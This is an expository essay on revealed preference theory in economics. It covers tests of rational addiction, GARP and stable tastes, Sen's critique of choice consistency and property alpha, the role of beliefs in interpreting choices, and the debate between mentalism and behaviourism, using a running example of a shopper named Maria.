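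According to a footnote, the conclusion may not hold if stiffer competition also makes it harder for a firm to distinguish its product. So the prediction depends on an assumption about g, which nobody observes directly. If Maria pays €150 for the bracelet after seeing the advertisement, we can't tell from her purchase alone whether the ad changed her beliefs or her desires. An experimenter would have to correct the belief and see whether she still pays.

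### A prediction about next year's price

Economists have taken the theory furthest into data with cigarettes. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, supposed that a person's utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past consumption has built up. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

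c − δS,

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past consumption wear off. The person chooses a plan that maximizes her total utility over time, giving less weight to later dates.

If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes her worse off, but it can also make the next cigarette more valuable to her. She takes both effects into account, so the full price of a cigarette is its price in the shop plus the money value of the harm it will do later. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This happens when a larger stock raises the value of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

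Such a person responds to price changes before they happen. Suppose the government announces that a tax will make cigarettes dearer next year:

1. Maria expects to smoke less next year, because cigarettes will cost more.
2. Smoking now would make next year's cigarettes more valuable to her, but she now plans to smoke fewer of them, so this benefit shrinks.
3. She therefore smokes less this year, although the price has not yet changed.

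A smoker with an ordinary habit doesn't look ahead, and so responds to a tax only when it takes effect. Becker and Murphy proposed the response to expected prices as a major way to distinguish this smoker from a rational addict, and Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, call it the key empirical prediction of the rational addiction model.

Becker and Murphy saw evidence of foresight in how the public reacted to health news. By one estimate they cite, cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Smoking also fell by more than a third among men aged 21 to 24, for whom most of the harm lay decades away. These declines show that many people care about their future health, but they are weaker evidence that smokers follow a consistent plan, since a sudden fright could have had the same effect.

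The prediction about prices relies on more than maximization. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their definition of rationality lets people discount the future as heavily as they like, or even ignore it entirely. If smokers did not react to next year's price, an economist could conclude that they discount the future heavily and still assume that they maximize utility.

Discounting also brought differences in taste back into the theory. Becker and Murphy suggest that educated people smoke less partly because they are more patient. Eleven years earlier, Stigler and Becker had dismissed differences in taste as "a convenient crutch" and held that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting.

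The two papers even differ on taxes. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use. In Becker and Murphy's model, the long-run effect of a price change tends to be larger the more addictive the good is. Both papers assume stable tastes, so the difference must come from how they represent the effects of past use.

### Cigarettes and milk

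Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested whether people smoke more when past and future prices are lower. Their results tended to support the model. They also found that consumption responds to a price change almost twice as strongly in the long run as in the short run, so a rise in the federal cigarette tax would eventually bring in considerably less extra revenue than at first.

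The usual equation for such tests, in its simplest form, is

cₜ = k₀ + k₁cₜ₋₁ + k₂pₜ + k₃cₜ₊₁,

where cₜ is consumption in year t and pₜ is the price. If k₁ is positive, past smoking encourages present smoking. If k₃ is positive, people who will smoke more next year also smoke more this year, which economists have read as a sign that they look ahead.

Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied this method to foods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and in the Canadian data milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

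Suppose, for example, that people gradually lose interest in milk, and consumption per person falls from 100 liters a year to 98, then 96, then 94. Each of the two middle figures is halfway between its neighbors, so the equation fits perfectly with k₁ and k₃ both equal to one half, even though nobody in the example has a milk habit or thinks about next year. Any good whose consumption changes slowly can produce a similar pattern.

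Auld and Grootendorst confirmed with simulations that false positives are likely when consumption is this persistent, or when demand causes even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that time-series data often cannot distinguish rational addiction from persistence. Smokers may still look ahead, but a positive k₃ is poor evidence that they do if the estimate for milk is also positive.

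Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory of rational addiction and argue that the problem lies in the equation used to test it. A person's best consumption plan satisfies that equation, but so do infinitely many other paths on which consumption eventually explodes. They therefore use an equation that describes only the best plan. It relates this year's consumption to last year's and to past, present and future prices, but not to next year's consumption. A steady decline in milk drinking then appears as persistence, and only a response to future prices counts as evidence of foresight. When they applied this equation to the same Canadian data, they found that cigarettes fit the theory while milk, eggs and oranges do not.

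This is an improvement, because the method can now reject the theory for goods to which it shouldn't apply. But Dragone and Raggi's criterion for foresight is looser than Becker and Murphy's. In the original model, an expected price rise reduces present consumption of an addictive good. Dragone and Raggi count an effect in either direction as foresight, because people might also stock up before a tax.

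Even a clear response to future prices would not show that smokers carry out consistent plans. In Gruber and Koszegi's version of the model, people discount the future in a way that makes them change their plans as time passes, so a smoker might intend every month to quit the next. These smokers also respond to announced taxes. Dragone and Raggi accept that no sharp empirical test separates the two versions.

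### Skill as a new source of freedom

If tastes are assumed to be stable, an economist can't change the utility function to fit each purchase, but can still change the skills and shadow prices. Hodgson makes this objection to Becker's later work, in which people are born with a fixed "meta-preference function" and gradually learn what suits it. He argues that one can always adjust such a function to fit the data. The disagreement over taxes supports his view that the predictions come from the added assumptions, as they do in the voting models. He also thinks that a function fixed at birth conflicts with what neuroscientists know about brain development.

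Maria's second dataset shows that a change in skills can explain even purchases that violate GARP. Suppose she always wants as many dishes as possible, with equal numbers of bread dishes and apple dishes. At first she can make one bread dish from a loaf and two apple dishes from an apple. On the first trip she buys 4 loaves and 2 apples, which make 4 dishes of each kind. Before the second trip she learns to make four bread dishes from a loaf. She then buys 2 loaves and 4 apples, which make 8 of each. Both purchases are the best she can afford, and her taste for dishes never changed. They still violate GARP because the test compares loaves and apples, and the number of dishes she can make from a loaf has changed.

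Stable tastes in Stigler and Becker's sense do not imply that purchases satisfy GARP. A GARP test also assumes that skills and information stay the same. If economists can assume any skills at any time, they can rationalize any purchases, much as they could by assuming hidden costs that vary from one choice to the next.

Stigler and Becker reply that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas prices and incomes have to obey the laws of demand. In the example, if the original prices return and Maria keeps her new skill, she should buy 2.5 loaves and 5 apples, enough for 10 dishes of each kind. If she goes back to 4 loaves and 2 apples, the economist has to suppose that she forgot the skill, and anyone who watches her cook can check that.

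The reply is convincing where someone can measure the skill or the cost. Stigler and Becker's account of habit is a good example. They suppose that a shopper looks around for the cheapest seller, buys there for a while, and searches again when the price has crept up. The number of purchases between searches that costs her least is approximately

r = √(2C ÷ δp),

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price she finds, and δ is now the rate at which the price rises with each purchase. If a search costs Maria €5 of her time, bread costs €2 and the price rises by 5 percent each time, she should search once every 10 purchases. If her time becomes four times as valuable, she should search once every 20. An economist can observe her wage and how often she changes shops, so this explanation of habit can fail in a way that an appeal to her love of tradition can't.

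Their account of fashion also has observable consequences. If people follow fashion to gain distinction, fashions should occur mainly in visible goods that wear out fairly soon, such as clothes, and not in car pistons. But nobody has a comparable measure of the prestige in a bracelet or a heroin user's capacity for euphoria. Hodgson's objection still applies where the only evidence for a shadow price is the behavior it is supposed to explain.

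### How many sets of tastes

Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Identical tastes are a stronger assumption than stable ones, and one can test whether tastes are identical by treating many people's purchases as if one person had made them. If everyone maximizes the same utility function over goods, the pooled purchases satisfy GARP.

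When no single utility function can rationalize every consumer's choices, an economist can ask how many are needed. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, divide consumers into the smallest number of groups such that one utility function rationalizes all the choices within each group. In survey data with 500 observations, they needed only four or five groups. At worst they would have needed 500, since a single purchase never violates GARP.

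Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, turns a version of this calculation into a graph-coloring problem. Each person is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the two people's purchases together violate WARP. Joined dots must have different colors. The smallest number of colors that works is the number of types needed to remove every violation of WARP.

Suppose Maria buys 4 loaves and 2 apples when loaves cost €2 and apples €1, and Tom buys 2 loaves and 4 apples when loaves cost €1 and apples €2. Each could have bought the other's bundle for less, so they must belong to different preference types. Their friend Ana buys 6 loaves and 6 apples with €12 when both cost €1. Her bundle would have cost €18 at Maria's or Tom's prices, which is more than either of them spent, so her choice is consistent with both of theirs. Two types are therefore enough to explain all three choices, but Ana could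 belong to either.

At least four or five preference types are needed to explain Crawford and Pendakur's data, and the true number may be much larger. If budgets seldom cross, one utility function can fit the choices of people with very different tastes, just as erratic shoppers can pass GARP. More observations could raise the minimum but not lower it.

The result still counts against the simplest version of identical tastes, in which everyone ranks market goods the same way. It does not refute Stigler and Becker, who assumed identical tastes for commodities such as meals and prestige. They could attribute the four or five types to differences in skill, time or information. That explanation would be more convincing if measures of these differences, such as education or wages, predicted which people can share a type.

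## Sen's argument that choices are not consistent or inconsistent in themselves

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned how much choices reveal about tastes, while Stigler and Becker wanted economists to stop explaining behavior by differences in taste. He began in 1973 with the meaning of "preference". By 1993 he was arguing that no set of choices is consistent or inconsistent in itself, because consistency depends on what the person was trying to do. If he is right, his argument affects every axiom of revealed preference, because each forbids certain combinations of choices regardless of the person's reasons.

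### One ranking for too many jobs

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) objected to treating choice and preference as the same thing. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each cares only about his own sentence but follows a rule against betraying a partner, so both stay silent. An observer who equates preference with choice will wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence.

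In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) summed up the earlier objection by saying that the revealed preference approach presumes too little, because choices are not our only evidence of what people prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

The 1977 paper also attacked what Sen called definitional egoism. If we define Maria's preference as whatever she chooses, and her utility as a number that represents this preference, then she maximizes her own utility whether she is an egoist or a "raving altruist". Sen thought that explaining choices by preferences, while defining preferences by choices, produced a "remarkably mute theory". Joseph Butler had argued against a similar trick in sermons published in 1726.

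Sen did not think the theory was empty, because inconsistent choices could refute it, and he wrote that the demand for consistency has "surprising cutting power". He guessed that if economists were polled, some would call the theory unfalsifiable, some falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some plainly false.

Sen proposed separating sympathy from commitment. Suppose Maria gives up her Saturday to help Tom move house. If his stress upsets her and helping him makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy, and his welfare is part of hers. If she would be happier in bed but thinks that neighbors should help each other, she acts from commitment. Economists could say that keeping a commitment gives her satisfaction. According to Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Sen found this inadequate because people often keep commitments out of a sense of duty and are worse off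 for it.

A utility function can fit Maria's choice in either case, but in the second case it no longer measures how well off she is. The title of *Rational Fools* comes from a passage, reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), about using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who has no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". *Rational Fools* proposes adding rankings of rankings, which could represent Maria's wish that she had the preferences of a more generous neighbor.

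None of this undermines the axioms. A person with commitments can satisfy GARP as easily as an egoist can, and the students who shared money with a partner did satisfy it. Sen later challenged the axioms themselves.

### Three ways to break a weak condition

The condition at issue is that if someone chooses an option from a menu, she must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Economists call this contraction consistency, Chernoff's condition or property α. In symbols, where C(S) is the set of options she chooses from menu S,

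if S ⊆ T, x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S, then x ∈ C(S).

Under α, if Maria takes soup when the canteen has soup, salad and pasta, she must still take soup when the pasta runs out. If she makes one choice from each of the canteen's four menus, α excludes the same 18 patterns as WARP. If she may accept several dishes, α excludes less than WARP. Suppose she would accept either soup or salad from a menu of those two, but only soup once pasta is added. This satisfies α, because soup remains acceptable on the smaller menu, but violates WARP. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls α the weakest of the classical conditions and admits it seems hard to resist.

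Sen offered several cases in which a sensible person violates it:

| Case | Smaller menu | Choice | Larger menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit basket | An apple, or nothing | Nothing | An apple, another apple, or nothing | An apple |
| Cake | Small or medium slice | Small | Small, medium or large slice | Medium |
| Invitation | Tea with an acquaintance, or staying away | Tea | Tea, cocaine, or staying away | Staying away |

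In each row the person chooses something from the larger menu that she rejected when the menu was smaller. In the first case she follows a norm against taking the last apple. In the second she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the biggest slice, so an option's position in the menu matters to her. In the third she learns something about the acquaintance from the larger menu, which includes cocaine. These are all examples of menu dependence, in which the ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer.

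Such examples are older than Sen's paper. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) traces them to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the book's example, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. The waiter then mentions that there are also frogs' legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak, because only a good restaurant would serve those dishes and a good restaurant can be trusted to cook steak well.

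Luce and Raiffa's other example is an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose the arbitrator wants to keep the larger of the two shortfalls as small as possible, and must choose one of these settlements between Maria and Tom:

| Settlement | Maria gets | Tom gets | Larger shortfall, all four available | Larger shortfall, C unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
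| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With all four options available, the arbitrator picks A. Without C, the most Maria could get is 5. A gives her that much but leaves Tom 5 short of the most he could get, so the arbitrator switches to B. This violates α, although the arbitrator applied the same rule both times.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the restaurant differs from the arbitration because we can describe a good steak without mentioning the menu, which only helps the customer guess how good the steak will be. But we can't describe a shortfall, or the last apple in the basket, without referring to what else was available.

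### Choices are not statements

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two statements can contradict each other because of what they assert. "The apple is ripe" and "the apple is not ripe" cannot both be true.
2. Choices are not statements. Taking an apple on Monday and leaving one on Tuesday are two events, and both can happen.
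3. To find a contradiction, we have to attach a statement to each choice, such as "an apple is better than nothing" on Monday and "nothing is better than an apple" on Tuesday.
4. Which statements we should attach depends on what the person was trying to do. If she wanted an apple but not the last one, the statements are "one of several apples is better than nothing" and "nothing is better than the last apple". These are compatible.
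5. So we can't tell whether choices are consistent without an aim, value or norm from outside them.

In Baccelli's version of the argument, each chooser has a twin. Suppose Maria and her twin have the same beliefs, and both take an apple when the basket is full but not when only one is left. Maria is being polite, while her twin doesn't care about manners and just wants an apple. Only Maria's choices make sense, although a record of what each of them took would be identical.

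Choices can also satisfy α and still conflict with the chooser's aim. Suppose Maria wants the second-largest slice of cake on offer. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, and takes it again when offered only the small and the medium. Her choices satisfy α, but the second time she takes the largest slice on offer, which she meant to avoid.

Sen held that someone with menu-dependent preferences can still be maximizing, since for each menu "there is a clear and cogent ordering" (quoted in Osmani). If the ordering could vary from menu to menu without restriction, his claim would be only that each choice maximizes some ranking, which no observation can refute. But the polite cake eater follows one rule on every menu, and she would break it by taking the largest of four slices.

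The 1993 paper also applied the idea to social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of turning individuals' rankings into a social decision satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One possible way to avoid this result was to stop requiring society's choices to be internally consistent. Sen ruled this out by extending the theorem so that it holds without any such requirement.

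### The act of choosing

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen developed the idea that people care about how an outcome comes about. He distinguished a culmination outcome, such as having an apple, from a comprehensive outcome, such as having an apple by taking the last one from the basket. One of his examples, which Baccelli discusses, is a reader in an authoritarian country who chooses to read the official newspaper while a dissident one is available. If the government bans the dissident paper, he reads nothing, because he doesn't want the government to choose for him.

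Sen also distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. The two coincide if a person can compare every pair of options. Suppose Maria can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Berlin, but would prefer the Rome job with an extra €100 a month to the same job without it. She might take Rome over Berlin on one occasion, and Berlin over the better-paid Rome job on another. These choices and her preference for better pay form a cycle, yet she never took a job that she considered worse than the one she turned down. Indifference wouldn't explain her choices, because if she considered Rome and Berlin equally good, she should have taken the better-paid Rome job over Berlin.

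*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among lotteries. Compliance with α improved by 29 percentage points over the experiment, but 101 subjects (33 percent) still violated it in their last 15 decisions, making this the most persistent kind of violation. The paper suggests that the result could support Sen. This support is weak because people who violate α may be making mistakes, and the improvement with practice suggests that many were.

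### Redescribing the options

A natural reply is that Sen has described the options badly. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that the description should include every feature the person needs to apply her rule, and that Sen's inconsistencies then disappear. Neumann would describe a slice as "the second-largest slice", which is a fact about it whatever anyone thinks of greed, and would leave the norm itself out of the description.

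This works very well for the cake. Four slices of different sizes make 11 menus of two or more, and choices from them can form 20,736 patterns. If we identify slices by size and rule out ties, utility maximization allows 24 of these patterns, one for each ranking. If we identify them by their position in the menu, all six pairs become the same menu, "largest and second largest", and all four sets of three also become a single menu. Maria must then take the same position from every pair. From three slices she must either keep to that position or take the third largest, and from four she must either keep to her position from three or take the smallest. That allows only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, so identifying slices by position makes the hypothesis stricter.

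Other redescriptions weaken it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out a general method in which we ask, for each option, whether choosing it from one menu rather than another makes a difference that matters to the person. If it never does, we get the ordinary theory, and if it always does, the axioms rule out nothing, as with the dated fruit. Between these extremes, we might distinguish only the last apple from an apple with others beside it.

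The method doesn't determine where to draw these distinctions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take them as given from outside the record of choices, and conclude that redescription doesn't refute Sen's basic point. We have to know something about Maria's aims to know that position matters for her cake and the date doesn't. Broome raised this difficulty about dividing options, and Sen's argument applies it to the axioms economists use in practice.

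*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds the same gap between choices and the motives behind them in a formal model. The model describes people who also care about what their rejected options would have yielded. If we record only the outcomes they choose, their choices can violate both WARP and α. Their choices between pairs can form a cycle even when the same utility function applies to every pair.

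### Building the norm into the axioms

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura leave the options unchanged and shorten the menus. In their approach, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out, a norm specifies which options on each menu are forbidden. We remove these and require choices from the remaining options to be consistent.

When the basket holds one apple, the norm forbids taking it, so Maria may only take nothing. When it holds two, she may take either. Her choices no longer violate α, because the apple she took from the larger menu was not a permitted option on the smaller one.

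Allowing for the norm still rules out some combinations of choices. Suppose one basket holds two apples and another holds the same two apples and a single pear. The norm forbids taking the pear, so Maria's permitted options are the same for both baskets. If she takes an apple from one basket and nothing from the other, her choices are inconsistent even given the norm.

But the economist has to know the norm before seeing the choices. An economist who invented it afterward could suppose that it forbade everything Maria didn't choose. The only permitted option on each menu would then be the one she took, so any behavior would count as consistent.

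Bhattacharyya and colleagues have a different objection, that the approach assumes people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, although he would leave the last pear, because politeness is only one of the things he considers. They also doubt that the approach suits the arbitrator, who counts a shortfall against a settlement but doesn't regard any settlement as forbidden.

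Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner changed the definition of rationalizing instead. In their version, a person takes the best options on the menu if several tie, but if one option is uniquely best, she leaves it and takes the best of the rest. This fits a guest who avoids taking the single best item, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that it is tailored to that kind of example.

### The neo-Samuelsonian reply

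Some defenders of revealed preference, now known as neo-Samuelsonians, say Sen is attacking a position they don't hold. They accept that people have motives and that psychological processes lie behind their choices. For them, a preference ranking summarizes choices, so it makes no difference to the theory whether Maria left the apple to be polite or because she wasn't hungry.

Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern revealed preference theory evades some of Sen's criticism, but that the criticism remains relevant outside consumer choice and markets. Hédoin thinks that incomplete preferences and the several levels at which agency can exist are especially hard to fit into the theory. These difficulties matter because some of the theory's supporters want to extend it well beyond economics.

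The restriction to consumer choice seems right to me only in the sense that shopping comes with a conventional list of options.

Economists who study groceries agree to describe purchases by quantity, and supermarket shoppers rarely worry about taking the last apple. There is no similar agreement about how to describe choices at a party or in a committee. A neo-Samuelsonian can still summarize the polite guest's choices, but has to decide whether the last apple is the same option as any other apple. Deciding which choices to compare therefore requires knowing the guest's motive, which the neo-Samuelsonian could ignore when only summarizing choices.

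### Whether Sen claimed too much

Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's 1993 paper. The negative claim is that no formal condition on choices is always valid as a standard of rationality. The positive claim is that such a condition is valid only under assumptions about preferences. Baccelli argues that Sen's examples support only the positive claim.

The invitation to tea violates α only if the menus come in a certain order. If Maria hears about the cocaine first, and the acquaintance later offers only tea, she will presumably still stay away, and her choices satisfy α. The theory is about a set of menus with no order, so Baccelli thinks we should ask what she would choose once she has learned everything she can from the menus. One could reply that each menu is a separate hypothetical situation, in which she knows only what she can learn from that menu. Baccelli acknowledges that the criticism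 depends on rejecting this reply.

The newspaper reader cares about which menu he faces. If he could choose between a country with the dissident paper and one without it, he would choose the first, and his choices among menus can satisfy α. The cake eater satisfies α once we describe slices by position. Baccelli concludes that rational choices always seem to respect α in some form, but we can't know which form without knowing something about the person's preferences.

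Sen's argument is a problem for theorists who want to do without preferences altogether. Their theorems require α to hold generally, but they can defend α against Sen's examples only by appealing to what the chooser cares about.

Whether the negative claim holds depends on whether α applies to options as an observer lists them or as the chooser sees them. Sen's examples are exceptions to α on the first reading but may not be on the second. The problem with the second reading is that dividing options finely enough makes any choices consistent. Baccelli's defense is persuasive for the cake because the description by position is simple and might not have fit the choices.

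### What this does to a GARP test

A computer can check GARP without knowing anything about a shopper's aims, but whether a violation makes her inconsistent depends on those aims. Maria's second dataset violates GARP: she bought 4 loaves and 2 apples when a loaf cost €2 and an apple €1, and 2 loaves and 4 apples when the prices were swapped. But if she was cooking for guests and wanted to impress them by spending 80 percent of her €10 on whichever ingredient was more expensive, these were exactly the bundles to buy.

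The violation still proves that no locally non-satiated ranking of quantities of bread and apples fits her purchases, whatever her aims. Her own rule is also testable. If she follows it when a loaf costs €1 and an apple €4, she will spend her €10 on 2 loaves and 2 apples. Sen's argument shows that we cannot infer from the violation that she chose badly or at random unless we assume that she cared about quantities and wanted more of them.

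In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes, but allows that there are still pragmatic reasons for using conditions of internal consistency. The assumption about aims is safer in some settings than in others. Sippel's students consumed their cola and candy alone, so none of them had to leave the last can for somebody else. In a shop, a high price may suggest high quality, so the price can convey information, as the offer of cocaine did.

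Passing a consistency test also depends on assumptions about aims. A utility function for chips and juice fits the choices of most of the economists whom Harbaugh and colleagues interviewed, but the economists' aim was to avoid embarrassment.

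## Why choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs

Sen argued that we can't interpret choices without knowing the chooser's aims. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we also need to know her beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he concluded that economists should therefore give up the notion of revealed preference altogether.

His example is the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* quotes it from a later book. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, apparently dead. She has only taken a potion that imitates death, but he doesn't know this, so he takes poison. His actual options are to die or to elope with Juliet, and he chooses to die. If choices define preferences, Romeo prefers death to life with Juliet. He plainly doesn't. He chooses death because he is wrong about his options.

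### One choice and two opposite preferences

Suppose the canteen puts soup in one sealed pot and salad in another, and Maria takes the left pot. Let p be the probability she gives to the soup being on the left, and let u be her utility function. If she maximizes expected utility, the left pot is worth more to her than the right one by

(2p − 1) × (u(soup) − u(salad)).

If p is 0.9, the first factor is positive, so she took the left pot because she prefers soup. If p is 0.1, the first factor is negative, so she must prefer salad. If p is 0.5, the choice reveals nothing about her tastes.

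Consistency tests may not detect a false belief. Suppose three pots are correctly labeled soup, salad and pasta, and Maria ranks the dishes in that order. She wrongly believes that someone swapped the soup and pasta labels. If she makes all her choices before opening any pot, she will take the "pasta" pot over the "salad" pot, and either of them over the "soup" pot. These choices satisfy WARP on every menu, but an economist who trusts the labels will infer the reverse of her ranking.

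The economist Decancq doubts that the role of beliefs matters much in practice, because most applied work deals with situations where beliefs are fixed. That seems right for Sippel's students, who chose among familiar goods such as cola. The argument is weaker for people choosing a pension or a medical treatment, since they may disagree about what each option will do.

Economists can also try to measure beliefs through further choices, an approach Leonard Savage developed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). We could let Maria choose between a bet that pays €10 if the soup is on the left and one that pays €10 if it is on the right. If she takes the first bet, she presumably thinks the soup is more likely to be on the left, and we can then infer from her choice of pot that she prefers soup.

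But this assumes that €10 is worth the same to her wherever the soup is. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, but values money twice as much when the soup is on the left, will accept the same bets as someone who thinks the soup is on the left with probability 2/3 and values money equally in both cases. The assumption is harmless for soup but much less so for health insurance, because money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill.

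### Choosing strategies, caring about outcomes

Games make the problem worse because no player chooses the outcome alone. Suppose Maria can eat salad at home or go to Tom's, where Tom will decide whether to serve soup or pasta. She stays at home. If she was sure he would serve pasta, she may rank soup at Tom's first, salad at home second and pasta at Tom's last. If she was sure he would serve soup, she may have the opposite ranking.

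Maria's choices in this game can't reveal whether she prefers soup or pasta at Tom's, because Tom decides which to serve. And because she stays at home, we never see what Tom would have served, so we can't check whether her belief was right. We could ask her to choose between the two dishes on another occasion, but we would then have to assume that soup she picks herself is the same to her as soup Tom decides to serve. Sen's work on the act of choosing gives reasons to doubt that.

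Game theorists derive Maria's preferences over her strategies, "go" and "stay", from her beliefs and her preferences over outcomes. Decancq reports that Hausman calls the preferences over strategies "final" and those over outcomes "distal". If Maria likes Tom's soup and he tells her he is making it, we can predict that she will go, even though she has never gone before. An economist might leave out beliefs by assigning preferences directly to the strategies, but the explanation would then be that she stayed because she preferred staying, which is the circularity that critics of utility complained about.

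For Hausman, a preference is a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, and it causes her choices only in combination with her beliefs. A utility function represents this ranking. Decancq points out that this partly shifts the difficulty to the distal preferences, since someone still has to explain where they come from.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's mindless economics

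The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known defense of choice-only economics in a 2008 essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Choices are the only evidence that should count for or against an economic theory.
- A theory's content consists entirely of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are really one theory.
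- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something.

On this view, a utility function summarizes choices and describes nothing in the chooser's mind. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. Taken literally, this would make the maximization hypothesis true by definition. Gul and Pesendorfer can avoid this by saying that only consistent choices have a utility function, but then the two terms are not quite synonyms.

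Their argument against relying on psychology is better. If a new economic theory inspired by evidence about the mind or brain predicts new choices, we can test it on choices. If it doesn't, the change has no empirical content.

Romeo's case is less of a problem for this argument than it first appears, because the hypothesis that he prefers death to life with Juliet and the hypothesis that he thinks she is dead predict different choices if somebody tells him about the potion. Gul and Pesendorfer could therefore accept that beliefs matter and still test claims about beliefs using only choices. But they can't infer a preference from a single choice, or from any number of choices made under the same mistaken belief.

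Their argument is weaker on welfare, which they also define by choice. Schipper imagines a black box that selects x over y. By their definition it is better off with x, even if we open the box and find a machine. For any person choosing from a finite set of options, one could build a machine that makes the same choices, so we can't tell from any record of choices whether there is anyone in the box to benefit. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) argue that choices, even unlimited data on perfectly rational people, never reveal what makes people better off without further assumptions or other evidence, such as measures of happiness.

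### Dietrich and List on preferences as states of mind

Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind and not just ways of redescribing behavior. They distinguish two meanings of "revealed preference". One is a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is a claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. An economist can accept the rule and reject the claim, just as archaeologists use the pots and pans they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived.

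Their positive argument goes like this:

1. The best theories of economic decision-making contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat what our best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists treat electrons this way.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

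Dietrich and List therefore see a utility function as a simplified picture of a state that motivates the person. They don't identify this state with any particular brain process. Its role in producing action makes it a preference, or at least indicates that it is one.

They think this matters in practice because different states of mind can produce the same choices. Sen's dinner guest who avoids the largest apple may be following a norm of politeness or trying to win approval. Her choices so far fit both explanations, but asking her or observing her when nobody else is at the table might help show which is right.

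The second step of the argument seems to me weaker for economics than for physics. Economists have independent reasons to doubt their theories, since few people satisfy GARP exactly in long experiments, and many rank gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Dietrich and List allow for idealization, such as a physicist's simplified model of a planet. But a person whose ranking depends on the question may have no single ranking to idealize.

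Another difficulty is that the distinction between mentalism and its rival may not be sharp. In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, Clarke (2020) argues that hypotheses about states defined by their role reduce to hypotheses about how inputs lead to outputs. If "Maria prefers soup" means only that she is in whatever state makes her take soup under certain conditions, it seems to add little to saying that she would take soup under those conditions.

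### Thoma's middle position

The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepted in 2021 that economists need to know about beliefs, but defended the view that preferences are patterns in actual or hypothetical choices. She includes the beliefs in the description of the options. According to Beck, Thoma's proposal requires the description to be consistent with what the agent believes about their actions and the consequences, and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice.

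One of Thoma's examples is Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. On her account, Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream, so we don't predict that he will ask for more wasabi. Similarly, Romeo, who thought Juliet was dead, chose death over life without her. A utility function still summarizes the agent's choices, but with the options described as the agent sees them. Economists can use it without taking a view on the motives or psychological processes behind the choices, which Thoma counts as an advantage.

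Beck replies that Thoma is still relying on motives, only under another name. The features that would change Sam's choice are the features his preferences respond to, so Thoma needs the same information as someone who describes options by what the agent cares about. This may be less of a problem for Thoma than Beck thinks, because we could find out that Sam reacts to the taste of wasabi by varying the taste, without asking why he dislikes it.

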